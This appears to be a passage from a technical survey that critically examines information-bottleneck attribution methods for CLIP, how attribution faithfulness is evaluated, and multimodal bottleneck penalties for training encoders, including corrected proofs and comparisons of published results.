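M2IB clearly won on three of the four inputs, but its half-point lead on X-ray text is within the standard errors. These are its best results, and raising one similarity score is not enough to achieve them. However, the test measures whether the marked parts are useful for learning, and these may not be the parts the original CLIP used. A mask's shape can also leak information, since a grey patch in the outline of a dog still indicates a dog. Wang and colleagues recommend choosing M2IB's layer, β and noise variance by this same score, which favours a method with three settings to tune.

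The X-ray set comes with boxes that mark each finding. Wang and colleagues kept the areas of each map above a 75% threshold, then divided the area that the map and boxes shared by the total area they covered. M2IB scored 22.59%, compared with 21.65% for GAME, an attention-based method by Chefer and colleagues, and 21.6% for plain gradients. Wang and colleagues say the scores are low because M2IB outlines regions instead of drawing boxes and because the model was not trained in detection. The threshold may also lower the scores. If it always keeps the top quarter of a map's pixels, the score for a box covering a tenth of the image can be at most 40%.

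Overlap with an expert's box also depends on both whether the model uses the right part of the image and whether the map correctly shows which part it uses. If CLIP recognised a disease from a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray, a faithful map would mark the label and score zero. Box overlap is useful for someone who wants to locate findings, but it can't establish that a map is faithful.

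The last test replaces CLIP's weights with random numbers, starting from the final layer and working back, and checks whether the map changes. An edge detector's map would stay the same. M2IB's maps changed, so they do depend on the model. This rules out only the worst failure, a map that ignores the model, because a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent what they do. Wang and colleagues also noticed that randomising layer 9, where they had put the bottleneck, and the layers before it seemed to affect the map more than randomising the later layers. One possible explanation is that M2IB scores a patch partly by the size of its activations at the bottleneck, which later layers cannot alter.

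### NIB's averages

Zhu and colleagues report that NIB, their noise-free successor to M2IB, improves interpretability by an average of 9% for images and 58.83% for text. They tested it on Conceptual Captions, ImageNet and Flickr8k using only two metrics, confidence drop and confidence increase.

The averages come from their results table, which has six comparisons for images and six for text, across three datasets and two measures. Dividing NIB's advantage over M2IB in each comparison by the larger of the two scores, then averaging, gives 9.0% for images and 58.83% for text. Both figures therefore compare NIB with M2IB alone, although the abstract presents them as gains over state-of-the-art methods, and Wen and colleagues repeat that description of the text figure in their survey. The same calculation against the best competing method in each comparison gives about 5% for images and 34%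 for text.

NIB also loses or ties some comparisons. On Conceptual Captions, its text confidence increase was 43.95%, level with RISE and below GAME's 45.3%. On ImageNet, its image confidence increase was 53.1%, below RISE's 54%. On Flickr8k, it tied with M2IB on image confidence increase, at 28.1%, and its image confidence drop of 1.45 barely improved on M2IB's 1.47.

The large gains are in text confidence drop, and they depend heavily on the number of integration steps and even more on the choice of layer. On Conceptual Captions, the text drop worsened from 0.21 with five steps to 0.27 with ten and 0.47 with twenty, and it also worsened steadily on Flickr8k. Zhu and colleagues describe the change from five steps to twenty as a slight improvement, but their table shows the drop getting worse. At layer 9, NIB had the lowest text drop on all three datasets, but at layers 3 and 6 it did worse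 than RISE on all three. On images, the earlier layers gave a lower drop than layer 9.

Zhu and colleagues say they left out the other tests because retraining takes a lot of computation and because insertion and deletion scores normally need labels for a particular task, which they wanted to avoid. The computation is a real obstacle, but one can avoid the need for such labels by scoring a model on whether it retrieves the right caption for an image. Without such a test, the evidence for NIB depends on the same cosine similarity that NIB distributes over the input.

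### The same test in other hands

Huang and colleagues ran both methods again as baselines for TIB, their variant of M2IB with an adjustable noise level. Three groups have now measured confidence drop on samples of Conceptual Captions:

| Measured by | M2IB, images | NIB, images | M2IB, captions | NIB, captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1.11 | – | 1.06 | – |
| Zhu and colleagues | 1.12 | 0.94 | 1.71 | 0.27 |
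| Huang and colleagues | 1.11 | 1.03 | 0.90 | 1.13 |

The image scores agree closely, but the caption scores differ, and M2IB beats NIB in Huang and colleagues' results. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference, since Wang and colleagues report a standard error of 0.01. The groups may have used different settings or treated the removed tokens differently. Huang and colleagues had no obvious reason to favour M2IB, because it also beat their own method, which scored 1.10. NIB's advantage on text is hard to rely on until someone explains the discrepancy.

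M2IB did better than NIB on two of the three retraining scores that Huang and colleagues report, and worse on the third. They also measured how much the heat maps overlapped with marked objects in RefCOCO, a set of photographs with phrases that pick out particular objects. With matching captions, the overlap was 16.26% for TIB, 14.20% for M2IB and 11.96% for NIB, with standard deviations of one to two points across five runs.

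They handle unreliable maps by withholding some of them, treating high predicted noise variance from TIB as a sign of a poor match. Leaving out the 20% of pairs with the highest variance raised TIB's overlap to 18.11% and M2IB's to 15.05%. The gain is modest, but users can apply the filter to maps from any method.

### Insertion and deletion curves

Confidence tests use each heat map once, while insertion and deletion tests use its whole ranking of pixels. An insertion test starts from an empty image and adds pixels from the highest score to the lowest. A deletion test starts from the full image and removes them in the same order. At each step, the tester records how well the model performs. If the ranking is faithful, performance should rise quickly during insertion and fall quickly during deletion.

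Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, ran both tests on CLIP ViT-B/16, which cuts images into smaller patches than ViT-B/32 does. Their own method weights the features in CLIP's last attention layer by the gradient of the match score. They measured accuracy on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, with class names as captions, and averaged it over the steps. These are the results when the caption names the correct class:

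| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.384 | 0.246 | 0.137 |
| CLIPSurgery | 0.383 | 0.312 | 0.070 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.334 | 0.285 | 0.049 |
| GAME | 0.361 | 0.336 | 0.025 |
| M2IB | 0.335 | 0.363 | −0.028 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.268 | 0.342 | −0.074 |
| Attention rollout | 0.280 | 0.408 | −0.128 |

A negative value here doesn't prove that a map is worse than random, because a random order of pixels would also get one. Each step adds or removes 0.5% of the pixels, and the tests stop after 100 steps, when they have covered half the image. Suppose that the order is random and that CLIP's accuracy is f(k) when it sees a fraction k of the pixels. After the tests have added or removed a fraction p of the pixels, the insertion image shows p of the picture and the deletion image shows 1 − p, so the difference in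 accuracy is f(p) − f(1 − p). This is negative for every p below one half, as long as accuracy grows with the visible area. Over a full run, the second half would cancel the first and the total would be zero.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) measured this effect on a classifier of breast MRI scans. Over the full curves, a random order scored nearly the same for insertion (0.505) and deletion (0.512). Over only the first 30%, it scored 0.126 for insertion and 0.173 for deletion, a difference of −0.047 (insertion minus deletion).

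M2IB's −0.028 therefore means that, over the first half of the process, CLIP did slightly worse with only the top-ranked pixels than with everything except them. Zhao and colleagues' tables have no random order for comparison, so they don't show how far above chance M2IB is. The ranking is still informative because every method ran for the same number of steps. M2IB is weak in deletion, where it trails even Grad-CAM, but its insertion score matches MaskCLIP's. This should be expected of a bottleneck, because if its mask keeps only one of two dogs, inserting that dog restores the prediction, but deleting it leaves the other visible.

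Zhao and colleagues repeated the test on COCO, a set of captioned photographs, scoring CLIP on retrieval instead of classification. For M2IB's image maps, insertion minus deletion was −0.03 for finding the right image at the first attempt and 0.00 for finding the right caption. The text maps did far worse. The tests added or removed up to five words, one at a time, and M2IB's insertion scores were 0.005 for finding the image and 0.024 for finding the caption, compared with 0.115 and 0.230 for GAME. The words that M2IB ranked highest were therefore almost useless for retrieval, possibly because CLIP takes a caption's embedding from a token at the end of the text. By layer 9 that token may already hold much of the sentence's information, so M2IB could preserve the match by protecting that token without protecting the words themselves.

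There are reasons to treat these results with caution. On ImageNet, M2IB's insertion and deletion scores are identical to three decimal places whether the caption names the correct class or the class that CLIP predicted. Every other caption-dependent method scores differently with the two captions. Either M2IB's maps hardly responded to the caption in this experiment, or the experiment was run or reported incorrectly. Zhao and colleagues also used insertion and deletion scores on COCO to choose how many layers Grad-ECLIP should use, much as Wang and colleagues tuned M2IB on the retraining test. M2IB is sensitive to its settings, and Wang and colleagues had chosen theirs for a different CLIP model.

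The localisation results are no more consistent. On ImageNet images with outlined objects, Zhao and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.287 for Grad-ECLIP and 0.147 for M2IB. On RefCOCO, Huang and colleagues found 13.48% for Grad-ECLIP and 14.20% for M2IB, which is no real difference. Zhao and colleagues warn that localisation does not measure faithfulness, and their results support this, since CLIPSurgery had the best overlap but not the best insertion and deletion scores.

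Unlike the other tests, a user study measured whether people can use heat maps to predict CLIP's behavior. Its 34 participants were shown an image with two captions and asked which caption CLIP would score higher. Their accuracy was 67.6% without heat maps and 80.0% with Grad-ECLIP's. The study did not include M2IB's maps.

### What replaces the removed pixels

Every test that removes part of an image has to put something in its place, and the replacement may also affect the model's output. Poolpol and colleagues compared four replacements on 116 test scans, using seven kinds of heat map, none from a bottleneck. Three were fixed brightness values: one far darker than anything in the scans, one far brighter, and the darkest value in each scan. The fourth, attention masking, excludes the removed patches from the computation by stopping the transformer from attending to them.

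The ranking of the two best methods depended on the filling. Gradient attention rollout led with the very dark filling (0.346 against 0.347 for Grad-CAM, where lower is better), Grad-CAM led with the other two brightness values, and they tied at 0.336 with attention masking. These gaps are well within the confidence intervals, so the change in ranking alone is weak evidence. A more serious problem is that the random order scored 0.355 with the very dark filling, within the real methods' range of 0.346 to 0.358, which makes the test nearly useless with that filling. With attention masking, the random order scored 0.512, clearly worse than every real method.

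Poolpol and colleagues recommend attention masking for this reason. CLIP's image encoder is also a transformer, so testers could use masking on it too. Wang and colleagues' confidence test instead scales pixels towards zero, and their retraining test inserts an average colour. Neither is as extreme as the very dark filling in the MRI study, and filling with the scan's own darkest value did separate good maps from random ones. Still, small gaps between methods, such as 1.11 against 1.12, could easily depend on the choice of filling.

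In the MRI study, Poolpol and colleagues also warn against comparing class-specific maps with maps that ignore the class. When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all classes, its deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475. Attention rollout in the table above has a similar disadvantage, because it produces the same map regardless of the caption.

### Reaching the same output by another route

Even a heat map with a perfect insertion score might not show which features the model used on the original image, because the marked pixels could produce the right output through different features. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, call this pathway rerouting. To show that it happens, they built EQO, a method that optimises a map directly for its insertion score. EQO's maps were scattered fragments, yet on ImageNet they scored 0.729 with the classifier VGG16 and 0.849 with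 ResNet50, compared with 0.487 and 0.566 for the best established methods.

Zhang and McMillan then checked which internal features these scores depended on. For each image, they switched off channels in a late layer one at a time, always choosing the one that most reduced the probability of the originally predicted class, until that probability had halved. They then reran the insertion test with those channels off. Established methods kept between 36% and 46% of their scores, while EQO kept 79% on VGG16 and 82% on ResNet50, so EQO's scores had depended largely on other features. Switching off the same number of random channels barely changed any method's score.

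A second check started from an entirely black image and optimised the map towards each of 999 classes in turn. EQO obtained the requested class 94.7% of the time on VGG16 and 97.1% on ResNet50, even though the image contained nothing to explain. The mask had blended black with a reference colour to form a pattern that the classifier recognised.

Like EQO, M2IB fits a mask by gradient descent to keep an output score high, and its 768 adjustable channels per patch leave it many unusual ways to do so. It also has constraints that EQO lacks, including a penalty on everything it lets through and a limit of ten optimisation steps. Zhang and McMillan tested image classifiers but no bottleneck methods, so it is not known whether M2IB reroutes, though the maps it produces for mismatched captions are one reason to suspect that it can. NIB fits no mask, so it cannot exploit the score in this way, but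 its path runs through shrunken activations that CLIP does not produce for real images.

During optimisation, the proposed remedy, ClipGrad, sets to zero any part of the gradient that would push an internal activation further from its value on the original image. The strictest version cut the success rate on black images to 0.1%. It also reduced the surviving share of the score to 36% on VGG16 and 42% on ResNet50, in line with established methods. Its insertion scores of 0.512 and 0.590 were still slightly above theirs.

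Zhang and McMillan suggest that benchmarks pair insertion scores with a check of this kind, but they say their measures can only rank methods, not certify them. On DeiT-Small, a transformer, they switched off image patches instead of channels, and EQO kept 45% of its score, about the same as two established methods. The black-image check still worked there, with success rates of 99.5% for EQO and 0.1% with ClipGrad. For CLIP, whose image encoder is also a transformer, a blank image paired with an ordinary caption would probably be the better first test.

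## Training encoders to keep only what image and text share

A heat map doesn't change CLIP's embeddings, so removing unshared content from them requires retraining the encoders with a penalty on that content. Almudévar and colleagues use the squared distance between the image vector and the caption vector, which they add to the contrastive loss. Their proof that this penalty limits unshared content contains an error, but a corrected proof supports the same penalty and makes some of their results easier to interpret.

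### What contrastive training leaves behind

InfoNCE does not reward an encoder for recording the background, and barely penalizes it for doing so. In the toy world of dogs, cats, beaches and forests, o is the object and b is the background, each either +1 or −1. If the caption vector is (o, 0) and the image vector is (0.8o, 0.6b), both have length 1. A matching pair then has a cosine similarity of 0.8, and a dog picture with a cat caption has −0.8.

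InfoNCE divides these similarities by a temperature τ, which is the inverse of the learned scale in CLIP. At τ = 0.07, the value Almudévar and colleagues start training with, one competing cat caption adds about 10⁻¹⁰ nats to the loss, so dropping the background could reduce the loss by no more than that. At τ = 1, dropping the background would reduce the loss from 0.18 to 0.13 nats, which is a real incentive to drop it.

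Almudévar and colleagues measured how much unshared content survives in practice, using three sets of synthetic or laboratory images built from independent, labelled factors such as shape and size. They replaced the caption with a list of factor values so they could control exactly what the second input contained. They trained an image encoder and a factor encoder together with InfoNCE, leaving one factor out of the list each time, and then tested whether a linear classifier could predict the missing factor from the image code. The table gives the percentage of the factor's uncertainty that the classifier removed, first for a convolutional image encoder (ResNet20) and then for a small vision transformer.

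| Withheld factor | DSprites | MPI3D | Shapes3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 16.1 / 2.8 | 12.4 / 2.8 | 8.5 / 1.1 |
| Shape | 77.1 / 64.9 | 10.3 / 7.0 | 8.7 / 8.7 |
| Size | 66.3 / 30.7 | 37.8 / 20.8 | 7.2 / 6.9 |
| Object colour | – | 68.8 / 63.5 | 54.1 / 53.5 |

The high figures show that InfoNCE doesn't always remove unshared content. The low figures are weaker evidence that it sometimes does, because a linear classifier can miss information that is there. Deeper image encoders kept less of the withheld factors, and so did encoders trained at higher temperatures, as the toy calculation suggests. How much an encoder keeps therefore depends on its architecture and settings as well as on the loss. These percentages can't be applied to CLIP, because captions are much less tidy than lists of factor values.

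### The gap between image and text vectors

Contrastive models tend to place image vectors in one region of the shared space and text vectors in another, even when the image and text match. Researchers call this the modality gap. Almudévar and colleagues attribute it to information that the image and text don't share. If the image vector encodes the number of clouds and the text vector does not, the two vectors can't be identical.

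*Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists several rival explanations for the modality gap. Liang and colleagues, who first described the gap in 2022, proposed that random initialisation puts the two encoders' outputs in separate cones and that contrastive training keeps them there. Others blame the contrastive loss itself, the temperature, mismatched pairs, too little training, or data in which one modality carries more information than the other. The last explanation is closest to Almudévar and colleagues' account.

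The toy world shows that a gap and unshared content can occur separately. In both rows of the next table, all vectors have length 1 and InfoNCE can easily separate dogs from cats.

| Image vector | Text vector | Image-only bits | Distance between the two means | Average squared distance within pairs | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8o, 0.6b, 0) | (o, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| (0.6o, 0, 0.8) | (0.6o, 0, −0.8) | 0 | 1.6 | 2.56 | 1 |

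In the first row, the image vector encodes the background, even though the two sets of vectors have the same mean. In the second row, the image and text vectors encode only the object but are far apart.

The last column matters because Almudévar and colleagues measure alignment with CKA (centred kernel alignment), which compares how similar inputs are to each other under one encoder with how similar they are under the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each dataset they made 100 random choices of which factors to withhold, and found that image codes with more unshared information had lower CKA. But CKA subtracts the mean from each set of vectors first, so it can't detect a constant offset between them. The correlation is therefore evidence that unshared content changes the arrangement of the image vectors, but not evidence about what pushes the two regions apart. It also doesn't isolate a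 cause, since withholding more factors both increases the unshared content the image code can hold and reduces the content available to both encoders.

Closing the gap does not reliably improve a model, either. *Decipher the Modality Gap* cites two attempts to narrow it after training, one by shifting the vectors and one by deleting the few dimensions that contribute most to it. Both sometimes worsened performance on downstream tasks. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) concludes that the gap's effect, and therefore the right remedy, depends on how a task uses the vectors. For example, if a search ranks captions by the dot product of their vectors with an image's vector, adding the same vector to every caption changes all the scores equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. In a search over a mixed pool of images and captions, the same shift could change whether images or captions rank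 first.

### The penalty and what it bounds

Almudévar and colleagues define the essence, the part that image and caption share, by two properties. Given the essence, the image and caption provide no further information about each other, and given the caption, the essence provides no further information about the image. The nuisance N is independent of the essence and accounts for the rest of the image's information. A code Z is sufficient if it keeps all the information the image contains about the essence, and minimal if it contains no information about the nuisance, so that I(Z;N) = 0.

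This assumes that a code can capture all the information that image and text share and nothing else, which is often untrue. If the toy captions named the wrong animal one time in ten, image and caption would share only 0.53 bits. A code would still need the whole object bit to capture them, so it would also carry 0.47 bits that the caption doesn't share. DisentangledSSL, a method by Wang, Gupta and colleagues for learning separate codes, allows for such cases.

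For sufficiency, the loss uses InfoNCE in the usual way. For minimality, Almudévar and colleagues reason that I(Z;N) can't exceed I(Z;X), and then state that

I(Z;X) ≤ E KL( p(z|x) ‖ q(z|y) ),

where X is the image, Y the caption, p the image encoder and q the text encoder. If both encoders output Gaussians with the same fixed variance σ², the right-hand side equals the average of ‖μ_image − μ_text‖²/(2σ²). Dropping the constant gives the loss

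L = InfoNCE + β ‖μ_image − μ_text‖².

In the toy world, this inequality fails for object-only codes, where the right-hand side is 0 and I(Z;X) is 1 bit. The appendix with the proof adds no assumption that would exclude this case.

The slip is in one step. The proof splits I(Z;X) into the KL divergence above and the average of log( q(z|y) / p(z) ). It then rewrites this second term as minus a KL divergence, which could never be positive. That would be correct if the code z were independent of the caption y. But z comes from the image that y describes, and with the pairing kept, the second term equals

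I(Z;Y) − E KL( p(z|y) ‖ q(z|y) ),

where p(z|y) is the distribution of image codes over all the images that share caption y. In the toy example this is 1 − 0, exactly the missing bit. Moving I(Z;Y) to the other side gives

I(Z;X|Y) = E KL( p(z|x) ‖ q(z|y) ) − E KL( p(z|y) ‖ q(z|y) ) ≤ E KL( p(z|x) ‖ q(z|y) ).

Federici and colleagues proved this inequality in 2020, so the squared distance is best read as the penalty of a conditional bottleneck.

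The corrected version serves the original purpose better. Because the nuisance is independent of the caption, I(Z;N) is at most I(Z;X|Y), so the penalty limits image-only content without having to limit shared content. The same argument applies to text-only content, such as phrasing, with the roles of image and caption reversed.

The term dropped at the end explains the second row of the earlier table. In that row, the encoders' outputs differ by a constant offset, so the squared distance is large even though neither vector contains unshared content. Training can reduce the penalty by eliminating this offset, without removing any information about the background. A fall in the penalty therefore doesn't measure how much image-only content has been removed.

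In this formula, as in M2IB, β absorbs the variance σ², so the weight per nat is 2βσ². The distance is also zero when both encoders output the same constant vector, so only the other half of the loss prevents collapse. Federici and colleagues, who trained their own version with a different estimator for the reward, started β at about 10⁻⁴ and raised it gradually. Starting higher made the encoder collapse to a fixed output.

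### The same loss from another derivation

For vectors a and b of length 1, ‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2a·b. The loss then becomes

InfoNCE − 2β a·b + 2β,

and the last term has no effect on training. DisentangledSSL trains its shared code by minimising InfoNCE − β′ a·b, which is the same loss with β′ = 2β. Wang, Gupta and colleagues started from the conditional penalty and used a distribution on the sphere, the von Mises–Fisher distribution, instead of a Gaussian. That two papers reached one loss, one of them naming I(Z;X) as its target and the other I(Z;X|Y), is further reason to prefer the conditional reading.

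The unit-vector form also shows that the penalty changes CLIP's training only slightly. For a true pair with similarity s, InfoNCE contains the term −s/τ, and the penalty changes this to −(1/τ + 2β)s. The penalty does not change the comparison with the wrong captions. At τ = 0.07 and β = 0.1, the weight on the true pair rises from 14.3 to 14.5.

Such a small change can still matter, because InfoNCE barely pulls a pair together once the model confidently matches it. The magnitude of its gradient with respect to s is (1/τ)(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption. When p reaches 0.999, this is 0.014, while the penalty still contributes 0.2. The penalty therefore mainly affects pairs that the encoders already match correctly but whose vectors still differ.

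### Raising β on synthetic images

Almudévar and colleagues next varied β on ten of their 100 choices of withheld factors for each dataset, with the temperature fixed at 0.01. Larger values of β removed more of the withheld factors and raised CKA, but they also removed some of the shared factors, and accuracy on those fell.

The second result is surprising under the corrected reading, because the penalty does not apply to I(Z;X), which includes shared information. In these datasets the image determines every factor in the list, so a code can contain all the shared factors and nothing else, and an exact conditional penalty would be zero for that code. The damage must therefore come from the approximation or from training. Encoder error is one likely source. If the image encoder can't estimate an object's size precisely, its vector will differ from the one computed from the true size, and the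 penalty will favour a coarser code for which the two encoders' outputs match.

When the temperature was trainable, as it is in CLIP, much of the benefit disappeared. Training lowered the temperature as β rose, and at the highest values of β the image codes held about as much withheld content as they did with no penalty. Almudévar and colleagues call this "information homeostasis" and leave its cause open. The formula above suggests part of the explanation, since the penalty multiplies InfoNCE's weight on the true pair by 1 + 2βτ, which approaches 1 as τ falls. Low temperatures also preserve unshared content independently of the penalty. Anyone who uses this penalty should probably fix the temperature, or at least track it.

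### Captions and retrieval on COCO

The test on real photographs used a Q-Former, a small transformer that condenses an image encoder's output into 32 vectors as input to a language model. Almudévar and colleagues trained it on COCO with a frozen language model, using a contrastive loss and a captioning loss. They then added either the squared-distance penalty or a standard matching loss, which trains the model to classify pairs as matching or not. CIDEr and BLEU@4 measure how closely generated captions match human ones. Recall is the percentage of searches in which the right item comes first.

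| Added term | CIDEr | BLEU@4 | Image-to-text recall | Text-to-image recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 | 28.6 | 64.2 | 52.3 |
| Matching loss | 91.8 | 28.8 | 61.4 | 49.7 |
| Penalty, β = 0.01 | 92.3 | 29.1 | 64.0 | 52.3 |
| Penalty, β = 0.03 | 92.6 | 29.2 | 63.9 | 52.1 |
| Penalty, β = 0.1 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 63.0 | 50.4 |
| Penalty, β = 0.3 | 90.5 | 28.5 | 59.6 | 47.1 |

At β = 0.1, captioning improved by 1.3 CIDEr points, with a standard deviation of about 0.3, and text-to-image recall fell by 1.9. Lowering β to 0.03 kept most of the captioning gain with almost no loss in recall, while raising it to 0.3 made all results worse. The matching loss gave a worse trade-off between captioning and recall than β = 0.1 or β = 0.03.

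Finding the right photograph for a caption needs only content that the two share, so removing image-only content should not lower recall. Recall fell, so by β = 0.1 the penalty was evidently removing some shared content too, as it did on the synthetic images. COCO has no labelled list of what its captions omit, and Almudévar and colleagues did not measure how much image-only content the penalty removed. The better captions are consistent with their explanation that a text decoder can't use visual details that captions never mention, but they don't establish it.

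One of their examples, a photograph of a cat, shows both the hoped-for effect of the penalty and its drawback. Without the penalty, the model's caption mentioned a white blanket. With β = 0.01, the caption described a red blanket and a black and white cat. With β = 0.1, it kept the cat's colours and the bed but no longer mentioned a blanket.

### Estimating the conditional penalty directly

CIBR is a regulariser for CLIP that aims at the same conditional quantity by another route. Ji, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *CIBR*, add

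λ [ I(Z_image; X_image | X_text) + I(Z_text; X_text | X_image) ]

to the contrastive loss. They also argue that CLIP already approximates a bottleneck without the extra term, because limited capacity and the noise of training squeeze out whatever doesn't help matching. Their argument is only a sketch, and the codes that retained 77.1% of a withheld shape count against it as a general claim. It may hold in part, since Almudévar and colleagues did find less unshared content in deeper encoders. But that compression comes from the network and its settings, and the contrastive loss doesn't guarantee any.

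Ji and colleagues compute the penalty with MINE (mutual information neural estimation), which trains an extra network to distinguish true pairs of inputs and codes from shuffled ones. The estimate rises as the network separates them more clearly. Their formula is for ordinary mutual information and doesn't show how they condition on the other modality. Unlike the squared distance, the MINE estimate is a lower bound, so the encoder can reduce it by storing the background in a form that the extra network fails to detect.

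The reported gains are larger than those from the squared distance. With a ViT-B/32 image encoder, accuracy rose from 63.3% to 66.2% on ImageNet and from 63.1% to 68.0% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. Text-to-image recall on COCO rose from 58.6% to 63.4%. In classification, CIBR beat MaPLe, a method that learns prompts for both encoders, by 0.4 to 1.5 points on seven datasets. ImageNet accuracy peaked when λ was about 0.5.

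These results contrast with the Q-Former experiment, where a penalty with the same aim never raised recall, though the models and training differ too much for a direct comparison. Ji and colleagues do not report how much their results vary between runs. Their evidence that CIBR removes modality-specific content consists of heat maps and cluster plots, neither of which measures how much is removed. The gains could come from the extra term acting as a general regulariser.

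### A task label as the target

Other methods are also called "multimodal information bottleneck" but have a label for each example, so the label, rather than the other modality, determines what the encoder should keep. If the label in the toy world is the background, the ideal code keeps the beach or forest and drops the object, even though the object is what the image and caption share.

Mai, Zeng and Hu (2022), in *Multimodal Information Bottleneck*, predict the sentiment of short video clips from speech, voice and face. They place the bottleneck in three ways:

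- E-MIB merges the three inputs first and then compresses the result, with I(Z;Y) − βI(Z;X) as its objective, where Y is now the sentiment label and X the merged representation.
- L-MIB compresses each input separately, with the label as the target each time, and then merges the codes.
- C-MIB does both.

Compressing each input separately can discard synergy. If the sentiment depends on whether the words and the tone agree, each may fail to predict it alone, and the separate bottlenecks will then discard both as noise. L-MIB's loss reduces this problem by also rewarding correct predictions from the merged code, and Mai and colleagues expect a well-chosen β to reduce it further.

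On CMU-MOSI, a set of opinion videos, the same model without a penalty classified clips as positive or negative with 82.8% accuracy. E-MIB reached 85.3%, C-MIB 85.2% and L-MIB 84.6%. On seven-way ratings, E-MIB improved accuracy from 46.6% to 48.6%, but L-MIB lowered it to 45.8%. C-MIB was best on the larger CMU-MOSEI set, at 86.2% compared with 84.4% without a penalty. Because the baseline is the same model without a penalty, these gains are better evidence for a bottleneck than a lead over unrelated methods would be, but better predictions don't show what the codes contain.

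OMIB tries to replace trial and error over β with a formula. Wu, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Optimal Multimodal Information Bottleneck Representations*, minimise

−I(Z;Y) + β [ I(Z;X₁) + r I(Z;X₂) ],

where X₁ and X₂ are the two inputs. The weight r changes during training. If the second input has q times as much label information still missing from the code as the first, their formula simplifies to r = 2/(1 + q²). With equal amounts missing, r is 1. With twice as much missing from the second input, r falls to 0.4, so more of it can enter. On CREMA-D, which consists of actors' faces and voices, this weighting raised accuracy in recognising emotions from 62.2% to 63.6%.

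For β, Wu and colleagues claim that the code will hold all the label-relevant information and nothing else as long as

β ≤ 1 / ( 3 [ H(X₁) + H(X₂) − I(X₁;X₂) ] ).

The bracketed term is the total information in the two inputs, which is 3 bits in the toy world, so β could be at most 1/9. But the objective itself gives a higher threshold. If the label is the object, keeping that bit gains 1 and incurs a penalty of β(1 + r). Since r is always below 2, the bit is worth keeping whenever β is at most 1/3, however much else the image and caption contain.

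The discrepancy arises because the proof replaces I(Z;Y) with I(Z;Y) divided by the joint entropy of Z and Y. That division brings the total information into the bound, but the loss that Wu and colleagues train with contains no such ratio. The formula is also a problem for real images, because rescaling continuous features changes their entropy.

A bound that is too strict may still be useful. When the inputs contain more than one bit in total, the bound also satisfies the simpler threshold of 1/3. The usable range of β is often far below its theoretical limit, as the MNIST results with the original deep bottleneck showed. On synthetic data, Wu and colleagues varied β from 10⁻⁶ to 10 and found that accuracy was best near or below their bound and fell rapidly above it. These results support using the formula as a starting point for a search, but they don't support the guarantee.

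### What goes with the image-only content

Without a label, discarding what the image and caption don't share is safe only under Federici and colleagues' condition. For a task T, the image X must add no information about T once the caption Y is known (I(T;X|Y) = 0), and the caption must add none once the image is known (I(T;Y|X) = 0). If both hold, a code that keeps all the shared information predicts T as well as the image and caption together.

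Their own data satisfied this only roughly. One photograph in MIR-Flickr, a set of user-tagged pictures, was labeled "clouds", "sky" and "structures". Its tags included "colors" and "building" but neither clouds nor sky. A code that kept only what the picture and tags shared could easily lose the "clouds" and "sky" labels.

Calling the information that image and text don't share a "nuisance" obscures the fact that some tasks need it. Almudévar and colleagues define sufficiency by tasks that depend on the essence alone. For those tasks, the 77.1% of shape that survived in the DSprites codes is a defect, but it is the useful part of the embedding for anyone who wants to classify shapes. Their COCO experiment could not reveal the loss of such information, since captioning and retrieval reward a model for matching the content of captions. Questions about details the captions omit would be a better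 test.

More detailed captions reduce the damage. Federici and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which the two views are identical and the penalty has nothing to remove.

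## Learning separate codes for shared, image-only and text-only content

A separate code can keep what captions omit, but contrastive training doesn't reward an encoder for recording it. *Toward Structural Multimodal Representations* (2026) proves this for inputs built from independent factors. The mutual information between image and caption then depends only on the factors they share, so keeping the rest doesn't help the encoder raise it. The paper also concludes that the best contrastive code holds only shared content. That doesn't follow, because in the toy world of dogs, cats, beaches and forests, codes with and without the background reach the same loss.

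DisentangledSSL, the method of Wang, Gupta and colleagues, therefore uses one objective for the shared codes and another for the modality-specific ones.

### Two training steps

Step 1 trains a shared code for each modality. For an image X with caption Y, the image's shared code S_X maximises

I(S_X;Y) − β I(S_X;X|Y).

This is the conditional bottleneck. The caption's shared code S_Y has the same objective, with the image and caption swapped. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) also uses this conditional penalty to define a minimal code.

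Step 2 keeps both shared codes fixed and trains an image-only code U to maximise

I(U, S_Y; X) − λ I(U; S_X).

The coverage term, I(U, S_Y; X), is the information that U and the caption's shared code together give about the image. The overlap term, I(U; S_X), is what U duplicates from the image's own shared code. A text-only code has the mirror-image objective. In the toy world, where both shared codes hold the object, the scores are:

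| Image-only code U | Coverage, bits | Overlap, bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole image | 2 | 1 | 2 − λ |
| Object | 1 | 1 | 1 − λ |
| Constant | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The background beats the other three for any λ above 0, but a code missing from the table ties with it. This code is 1 for a dog on a beach or a cat in a forest, and 0 for the other two combinations. It is independent of the object, and anyone who knows both the code and the object can work out the background, so it also scores 2. But the code on its own gives no information about the background, so a perfect score in step 2 doesn't guarantee that a probe can read the background from the image-only code alone.

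Wang, Gupta and colleagues train the codes in sequence because making one code worse never improves the other. They also test a variant, JointOpt, that trains all the codes at once and has no β term.

### When no code holds exactly the shared part

Fischer's ideal of minimum necessary information now has an exact definition. A code Z reaches it if

I(Z;X) = I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y).

Such a code contains everything that image and caption share, and nothing else about the image. The object code in the toy world is an example, since all three quantities are 1 bit. *RePercENT* applies the same criterion to each pair of modalities.

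Real captions often rule such a code out. Wang, Gupta and colleagues give the example of a picture of geometric shapes with the caption "tall red cone". The picture shows the cone's exact height, but the word "tall" conveys only some of that information. This example rules out such a code only if writers use "tall" inconsistently. If they called every cone above a fixed height tall, a code that recorded only whether the cone passed that height would meet the definition.

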